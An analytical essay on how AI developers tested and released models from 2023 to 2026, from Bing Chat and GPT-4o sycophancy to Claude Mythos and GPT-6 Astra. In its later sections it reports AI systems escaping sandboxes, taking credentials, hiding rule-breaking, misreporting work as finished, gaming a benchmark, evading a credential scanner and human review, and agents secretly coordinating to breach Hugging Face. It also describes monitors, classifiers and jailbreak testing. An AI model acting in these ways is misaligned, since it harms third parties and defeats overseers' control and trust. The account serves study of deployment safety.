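Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users in 169 countries. A week after the launch, Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to it for two hours, deliberately pushing it out of its comfort zone. It told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft*). In its review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said that 71 percent of users had given the AI's answers a thumbs-up. It attributed the strange replies to conversations of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model about what it was answering, and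 to the model's tendency to copy the user's tone.

Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns. *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that the company was extending Bing to smartphones less than a week after making its main fixes. Microsoft soon announced a higher limit of six turns, with further increases to come, and a choice of precise, balanced or creative tone. It does not seem to have lost many customers over the episode. Fogden reported that Nadella later said Bing had passed 100 million daily users and credited much of the growth to AI search.

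Scott's claim is hard to accept as he put it. A few employees told to keep the bot talking for two hours could have found the problem, and Microsoft could have capped the length of conversations before the launch as easily as after it. Microsoft also had a precedent in the Twitter bot it withdrew in 2016, less than 24 hours after launch, because the bot had started posting racist abuse. But it could not easily have learned in advance how people would use Bing Chat. In its review, Microsoft noted that some treated the chat as "social entertainment", which it had not fully expected of a search engine.

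### GPT-4o and the shrinking time for tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could speak and interpret images, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to insiders cited in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google. The safety teams had nine days to assess the model and worked 20 hours a day or more. They asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she told them the date could not move.

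The Washington Post reported in July 2024 (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that OpenAI had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The tests were the first big trial of the company's Preparedness Framework. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete them but that the timing was "squeezed", and that the team said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future.

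The team had prepared for the rush by rehearsing the tests and lining up human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with Murati that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, but the deadline meant that the results could change which version OpenAI released and apparently not the release date.

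A fallback also helps only if the company learns of a problem before launch. Insiders told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified its testing when it launched GPT-4o, although the preliminary assessment was that the model was safe. A safety researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to do things. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium", and its own policy would have ruled out release at "high". OpenAI replied that the higher scores came from a flaw in the later tests, that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates, and that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute over the scores, but OpenAI's claim of safe use is weak evidence about persuasion because people are unlikely to report that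 a model has persuaded them of something false.

OpenAI released o1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, in September 2024 under pressure from investors. Kahn and colleagues report that Altman wanted it out almost as soon as training ended, largely to show potential backers that OpenAI was still ahead. The company was then seeking as much as $7 billion at a $150 billion valuation. Some staff thought o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough to release, and the team that refines models before launch was still working on it weeks afterwards. Two members of the board's safety committee defended the release, saying it "demonstrated rigorous evaluations".

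In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) says that testers used to have months. One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster, which is plausible for some tests but less so for those that depend on people probing a model at length.

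During the six months that testers had for GPT-4, Microsoft was trying the model on people in India. Bing Chat users also had it about five weeks before OpenAI launched it under its own name. The usual comparison of later releases with those six months therefore makes the earlier period look more careful than it was.

### The update that flattered users

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. The 25 April update unintentionally made ChatGPT more sycophantic. It began to flatter people, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

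OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about the cause. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers on several measures at once. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new score, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

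Before the launch, almost every measurement supported release. The automated tests looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. However, some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said that it "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but no test that could block a launch measured it. OpenAI released the new version based on the favourable measurements and later called this "the wrong call".

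Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake in the affair. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, is more sympathetic, arguing that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to check and that relying on a feeling is risky when nearly all of them look fine. But the signals were less independent than their number suggests. The A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn them, so a model that had learned to flatter users would score well because it flattered them. Microsoft's 71 percent approval figure for Bing's answers had a similar weakness, since it was little evidence of how Bing behaved in its longest conversations.

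The pressure on OpenAI seems to have come from the product's own popularity, which the company measured, trained for and then took as a reason to launch. OpenAI mentions no rival or deadline in its account. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Most importantly, it said it would block a launch over behavioural problems, such as deception or a flawed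 personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good.

### When OpenAI took GPT-4o away

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Users immediately protested on Reddit and X. Some had built their work around the old model, and others wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. Within about a day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and he soon conceded that suddenly removing a model people depended on had been a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with two weeks' notice, saying that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day.

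A small group of attached users, many of them paying, got one of the industry's most powerful companies to reverse a decision. The case is limited evidence about safety because OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a newer product, not withdrawn it as dangerous, but a safety withdrawal would face the same pressure. Some of what people missed was probably the warmth that had become excessive in April, and a company that tries to make its product less flattering may face objections from its most loyal customers. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update after four days, before many people had grown fond of it, whereas GPT-4o had been out for 15 months when it was replaced.

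### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI defends its releases as iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive models early so that the developer and the public can learn from real use. The policy began as a way of releasing slowly. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive writing. It published a small version first, then three larger ones over nine months. When it released the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay made sense because anyone could download GPT-2, so OpenAI could not recall a version after releasing it.

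ChatGPT runs on servers that OpenAI controls, so the company can correct or withdraw a model at any time. This control made gradual introduction a reason to release models early. Altman made that argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay published in February 2023, the month Bing Chat launched. He argued that society adapts better to a series of gradually stronger models than to one sudden jump, and that developers need a "tight feedback loop" between use and correction. A company that withheld its models until they were perfect would have to guess how people would use them, and governments would have less time to prepare.

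After the sycophancy affair, OpenAI made a narrower case for learning from deployment. It said it tests extensively before launch for severe dangers it already knows about, but for subtler faults, "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users." Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, had told Axios much the same in 2023: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Mehdi and disagrees, arguing that products should ideally stay in the lab until developers have fully tested them and made them safe, a standard no developer could meet if taken literally.

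The record from 2023 to 2025 supports OpenAI's argument less well than one might expect, because someone had usually noticed the fault first. Testers in India had received hostile replies from Bing, and expert testers had sensed that the April update was off. An employee raised the alarm about GPT-4o's persuasiveness. Users' attachment to GPT-4o was not a complete surprise either, since OpenAI researchers were already studying emotional reliance on its models, though their work was not yet part of the launch process. Public use did reveal the scale of these problems and how people used the products, such as holding two-hour conversations with a search engine. OpenAI says that it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But the main effect of public use was to make the faults so embarrassing that managers could no longer overrule doubts about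 them.

Criticizing OpenAI for overruling its testers involves some hindsight, because we hear about the doubts that proved right, and nobody outside the company knows how many others it overruled without any harm. If one in fifty such hunches is correct, a company that blocks a launch over every hunch will release very little. A less disruptive response would be to test for another week. OpenAI has mentioned no deadline for the April update, and a week's delay would have done almost no harm.

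Iterative deployment works best for faults that users can see and the company can reverse. Bing's outbursts and ChatGPT's flattery were both obvious, and each company had a remedy in place within days. If the flattery had been milder, users might have kept rating the model highly for months. Feedback also doesn't help with a harm that is over before anyone can respond, such as an attack that a model helped carry out.

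### What has changed since

OpenAI publicly kept at least one of its May 2025 promises by including results on sycophancy in GPT-5's system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's tests and risks. But in mid-April, about a week before the flattering update, it had loosened its policy on catastrophic risk, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the revised policy no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The disputed persuasion score of 2024 would therefore no longer block a launch under that policy. The revision also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

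Companies have since become more willing to delay models with dangerous abilities or to restrict their initial release. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, and in August 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This loses some of the benefits of iterative deployment, because a few selected customers will use a model in fewer ways than millions of people would, and the public learns later what it can do. A proposal from autumn 2026 would instead require companies to release a model publicly before they use it internally.

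## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, from internal use to general sale

Microsoft and OpenAI released their chatbots to the public and dealt with many of the faults afterwards. In 2026 Anthropic gave access to a more dangerous model, Claude Mythos Preview, in stages, first to its own staff and then to several dozen chosen organisations. Fifteen weeks after internal use began, it released a successor with extra safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic described both releases at length, so readers can follow one line of models from first internal use to general sale.

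### One day of checks before internal use

While Mythos Preview was in training, Anthropic saw signs that it would be far more capable than earlier models. Staff could normally use a new version as soon as tests during training looked good. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company feared damage to its own systems, so for the first time it kept a model away from its coding agents for 24 hours while a small group examined it.

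The group ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time. It looked for signs that the model was hiding dangerous abilities, measured how well the model could evade monitors, and replayed a week of real requests from staff. Security specialists tried to talk the model into stealing its own weights or Anthropic's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused. The group found no evidence of consistent hidden aims, but it found that the model was better than its predecessor at doing side tasks unnoticed and sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had skipped. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

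The checks missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one test, the model was instructed to break out of a sealed computer and message the researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Early versions also took passwords and similar credentials from a computer's memory. When a researcher asked for one evaluation to be stopped, the model also stopped everyone else's similar evaluations. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, the model appeared to know that it was breaking a rule and tried to hide it.

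Anthropic concedes that it did not know how risky these versions were when it gave them to staff. The worst behaviour was rare and appeared in long sessions on networked computers, which automated tests reproduce poorly, and the 24-hour limit led the group to focus on blatant failures. A week of checks would have been better than a day, but a small group might have missed behaviour this rare even in a month. Internal use therefore worked much as iterative deployment to the public does, by exposing faults that the tests had missed. Anthropic changed the model's training in response.

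Outsiders could not follow any of this at the time. Anthropic's latest public risk report, also from February, covered no model stronger than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published its first assessment of Mythos Preview six weeks after staff started using it.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to put the model on general sale. The company noted in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. It did so mainly because of the model's skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that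 automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at turning software flaws into working attacks, which is more dangerous than finding flaws so that they can be repaired. Opus 4.6 had succeeded with flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. In a formal version of the test, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 71 percent of attempts. Almost all its successes used the same two bugs, which the browser's makers have since fixed, but it still did far better than Opus 4.6 when Anthropic removed those bugs from the test.

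In April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's May post about a newer version, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

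With only ten attempts, a gap of that size in favour of the newer version would appear by chance nearly one time in five even if the two versions were equally good. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* adds that the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. The tests therefore show that Mythos Preview, once inside, could take over a small, weakly protected network, and many real networks fit that description. They don't show how it would fare against a bank's network.

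thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compares the decision with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, which rested on general caution. A public Mythos Preview, he argues, would have handed "anyone with a credit card" attacks on nearly all the software in use. The comparison favours Anthropic. It could name the harm and demonstrate it, and there was a remedy that mainly needed time, because every flaw the defenders fixed first was one that attackers could no longer use.

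### What the partners received and paid

Anthropic calls the restricted release Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for misuse but did not block them automatically, so they faced fewer restrictions on that work than ordinary customers.

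Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits were gone, partners would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. The partners agreed to share lessons with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Divided evenly among fifty-odd organisations, the credits come to just under $2 million each, which is trivial for Apple but a great deal for a volunteer project. They cost Anthropic less than their stated value, because that value is based on prices Anthropic sets itself. When Anthropic later expanded the programme, it chose organisations whose code many others depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

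Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so Anthropic alone had it for less than the six weeks between the two official dates.

### What internal use gained Anthropic

Partners could use Mythos Preview only for security work, but Anthropic's staff used it for their everyday research and engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This share is one sign of what staff gained, but it doesn't measure how much of the code was worth having or how much longer people would have taken to write the parts that mattered.

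A second measure is how much a model can speed up the code that trains a small language model. The score is the original training time divided by the new one, counting only versions that pass every correctness check. Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to reach a score of 4. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored about 3, and Mythos Preview scored about 52 in April 2026.

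Anthropic later found a bug in this test. Different runs had used different processors, so the scores partly reflected the hardware. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a repeat on identical processors, in which Opus 4 scored 3.95, Mythos Preview 60.81 and the newer Mythos 5 69.61. This reduces the improvement from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview only slightly, from about 17-fold to about 15-fold. One discrepancy remains in Anthropic's records. Anthropic published a score of 51.91 for Mythos Preview in April, but in June it listed that published score as 42.42.

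The larger problem is that speeding up a given piece of code is a task unusually well suited to an AI. The goal is exact, the feedback is quick, and somebody else has already decided the work is worth doing. In some runs, Mythos Preview also cheated by moving the computation outside the timed section, and Anthropic discarded those runs.

The gains look smaller when Anthropic estimates their effect on research as a whole. Technical staff thought Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need compute to test promising ideas. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. In the first weeks, staff credited the model with several major research contributions. Anthropic followed up and found that each was real but smaller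 or different than it had seemed, and in some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified. In a survey of 18 staff, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5. In 41 of them, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it was not. In another case, it tried to get around human review, already a bottleneck at Anthropic, by crediting its own code to a person so that the change would need one approval instead of two.

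Anthropic concluded in June that AI help was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it again reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI, although AI was by then leading about a quarter of its research work, according to its own R&D Automation Index. A smaller speedup could still be a large advantage. A developer that moves one and a half times as fast makes eighteen months of progress in a year, which matters a good deal when rivals are close behind.

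Anthropic's April calculation may also have been too low. It assumed that doubling progress would take ten times a fourfold gain, or about fortyfold. But METR's October assessment found that progress had nearly doubled, mostly because of AI, when staff reported only a twelvefold gain. Either a doubling takes much less than Anthropic assumed, or METR overestimated AI's contribution.

### What had changed by June

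On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Anyone could buy Fable 5, and the Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which had the safeguards against hacking removed.

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 7 April | 9 June | 9 June |
| Customers | Glasswing partners | Anyone | Glasswing partners at first |
| Price per million tokens, sent / produced | $25 / $125 after credits | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 |
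| Hacking requests | Monitored | Sent to a weaker model | Allowed |

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarks on how quickly the release came, less than three months after Anthropic had held that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model like this. The model had not become safer since then. Without its safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a working attack on Firefox in 88 percent of attempts, compared with 71 percent for Mythos Preview. The UK institute found the two models similar overall. Mythos 5 took over the simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts but failed on Cooling Tower.

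Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says a general release had become acceptable because new classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse, now protected the model. A simple detector checks Fable 5's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to intervene. If the system intervenes, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 normally answers instead, and the user is told. On ExploitBench, a set of hacking tasks, the classifiers caught 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns.

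Anthropic also invited outsiders to attack the classifiers. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks most or all of the forbidden uses at once, but the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

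Anthropic managed this in nine weeks partly by making the blocks crude. It wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, went to Opus 4.8, although the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions overall. This was a fairly responsible way to hurry, because the false alarms inconvenienced customers, whereas looser blocks would have let through attacks that harmed other people.

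Two other changes probably made the decision easier, though Anthropic did not base its argument on them. Glasswing partners had had nine weeks to repair their software, and Anthropic's lead in hacking was shrinking. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reproduces a chart from the UK institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber also fully took over the company network in its best attempts. Once a rival has the same ability, withholding a model does less to keep that ability out of circulation and may lose more customers.

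The risk from biology was less settled. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create new biological and chemical weapons, but called this a "much less clear" judgment than for earlier models. In one exercise, six teams, each made up of a biologist and an AI expert, used the model to work on a plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in the subject did better than all three teams with one, which suggests that the model supplied the missing expertise. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and "with significant uncertainty". It left a comprehensive review of the danger and the safeguards to a later report.

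METR, which tested a version before release, could not put an upper limit on the model's ability to automate AI research. It thought full automation of long projects unlikely, but said a more confident assessment would need more time and more information from Anthropic. So safety was not settled on 9 June. Anthropic had addressed the hacking risk enough to sell the model, had restricted its use in biology as a precaution, and was still working out the size of the remaining risk. It later suspended both models, then restored them.

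### Lost sales or sold scarcity

Restraint arguably cost Anthropic money during these months. From February, its staff had a far better model than anything on sale, but most customers waited until June for something comparable. Anthropic also gave the partners up to $100 million in credits, and every week of delay gave rivals a chance to catch up.

The loss was probably smaller than this suggests. Anthropic kept selling its Opus models and released two new ones, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, between April and June. It also lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, so it probably lost little by turning some customers away. Even in June, it planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity to include it again. Mythos Preview cost customers two and a half times as much as Fable 5 and was presumably more expensive to run. A general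 release in April would have taken chips from Opus customers or from research.

On the other reading, Anthropic used limited access as a selling point. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) calls the release a departure from how companies had launched their leading models. The release gave Anthropic the public backing of some of the world's largest technology companies and a reason to continue talks with American officials. It also let those companies build the model into their security work before they had to pay for it.

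Withholding the model also brought Anthropic publicity that was hard to match. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a draft announcement leaked before the launch, warning of models that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". The leak was apparently an accident. Still, a company's refusal to sell its product is unusually persuasive advertising. Anyone can see that a company has withheld a model, whereas Askell and colleagues expected buyers to have trouble judging how safe a model is.

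Anthropic kept the benefit to its own research throughout. Fable 5's classifiers also block requests to help develop rival frontier models, such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up developers whose safeguards may be weaker than its own. The concern is real, but the restriction also suits Anthropic, whose staff can use the same model to build its successor. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would grow reluctant to release models that accelerate AI research. Anthropic instead sold such a model and withheld that use from customers.

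Restricted access has also continued after the emergency that led to it. On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded programme that offers security professionals three levels of access to its current and future models.

The chip shortage does less to explain why Anthropic opened the model to everyone in June and more than halved the price. A company interested only in prestige would probably not have done that after nine weeks, and the UK institute's results show that the danger was more than marketing. Most likely, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because the model was dangerous, and could accept the delay because it was short of chips, gained in reputation and could keep using the model itself.

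The episode is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if caution required it to give up something it badly wanted. Anthropic faced the harder choice in the weeks after 24 February, when early versions of the model in use inside the company were taking credentials and hiding what they had done. It changed the training, and its staff kept using the model.

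## OpenAI's internal agents and the GPT-6 Astra decisions in 2026

OpenAI's models also broke rules inside the company in 2026, and OpenAI paused work on them several times. The most serious pause came after its agents broke into another company's systems. Between two of these pauses, OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the highest danger level in the company's own policy.

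### The long-horizon model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and was letting some staff use it under monitoring. According to OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), the model behaved in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models gave up when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

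One task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer meant to keep it off the internet, and then publishing its training method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and a series of later record-setting entries cited it. Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model, soon built on the unreleased model's research to produce one of them.

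On another occasion the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A security scanner recognised a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss such behaviour because each step may look harmless.

OpenAI suspended internal use of the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried for no good reason to connect to other employees' machines.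 The attempt failed, which presumably contributed to the low severity rating.

OpenAI had resumed limited access several weeks before the post and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since then. It saw the episode as further support for iterative deployment, in this case on a small and closely monitored scale. The incidents support that view, but they also show that a model used only inside the company can make mistakes that have effects outside it.

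### The Hugging Face breach

On the day that post appeared, OpenAI's investigators traced an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to OpenAI's own agents. The agents had been taking one of OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards off. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol.

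OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for help with their test, and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Much of this effort went into tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the answer that would earn them the point, but they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept working for days without gaining anything.

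OpenAI had warnings as early as late May, when an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm.

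Commercial pressure explains little of this directly, since OpenAI was running a safety test on a model it did not plan to sell. A more likely cause is that OpenAI protected its products better than its research. In a later version of the test, running its models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made it after improving its monitoring with what it learned from the attack.

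The company's policy had a similar gap. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. High models need adequate safeguards before deployment, but only Critical models need them during development as well. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. A research model of about the same scale probably fell short of Critical too, which would mean the policy required no special safeguards while OpenAI trained and tested it. METR had warned of this kind of pre-release harm in 2025.

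### The pauses of July and August

On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also locked away the weights of the research model, stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or might reach the internet, and moved staff to security and safety work. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly and then decided case by case what else could resume.

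The best-known measure was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI announced it on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), without saying when it took place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the pause after the breach, which suggests it fell in late July and early August. The public therefore probably learned of it after it had ended. OpenAI later cited the pause as proof that it would slow down when it could not make its systems safe enough, while noting that it had not halted all research.

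On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

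OpenAI published this the next day and paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing a White House official, that the company also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Here OpenAI was following the rule for the Critical level in its own policy. The two-week pause had gone further than the policy seems to have required.

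On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first, so those researchers got the model back before others did. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave a figure only for monitoring, which took about 20 percent as much compute as the work it monitored. However, most of the processors taken off Astra soon went to other research.

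The longest known delay affected OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which was still on hold when the company published its account of the breach on 26 August. OpenAI restarted the run two days later, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place. *Path to Astra* describes the larger runs that OpenAI held back as training for future versions of Astra, so the hold delayed those versions and probably did little to delay Astra itself.

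### Why OpenAI decided to release Astra

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of hacking tasks that Anthropic had used to test Fable 5's safeguards. Astra might have seen some of those tasks in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported.

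OpenAI's policy allows the sale of such a model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI argued that Astra's safeguards did so, and addressed the risk of people misusing Astra separately from the risk of Astra taking harmful actions on its own.

OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more requests that could lead to misuse. When testers used jailbreaks to ask for forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI added classifiers, stricter rules for accounts it considered risky, and checks for attacks spread over several conversations. It let only a small group of testers use Astra for the most advanced hacking work. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

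OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack something on its own by taking the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face breach and surrounding them with tempting targets. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56 percent of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions. OpenAI also gave customers' copies of Astra a monitor that can stop a task, similar to the one it uses internally.

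OpenAI also argued that release would help defenders find flaws before attackers do and give many people access to advanced AI. It warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. As with Fable 5, these overly broad blocks made an earlier release possible.

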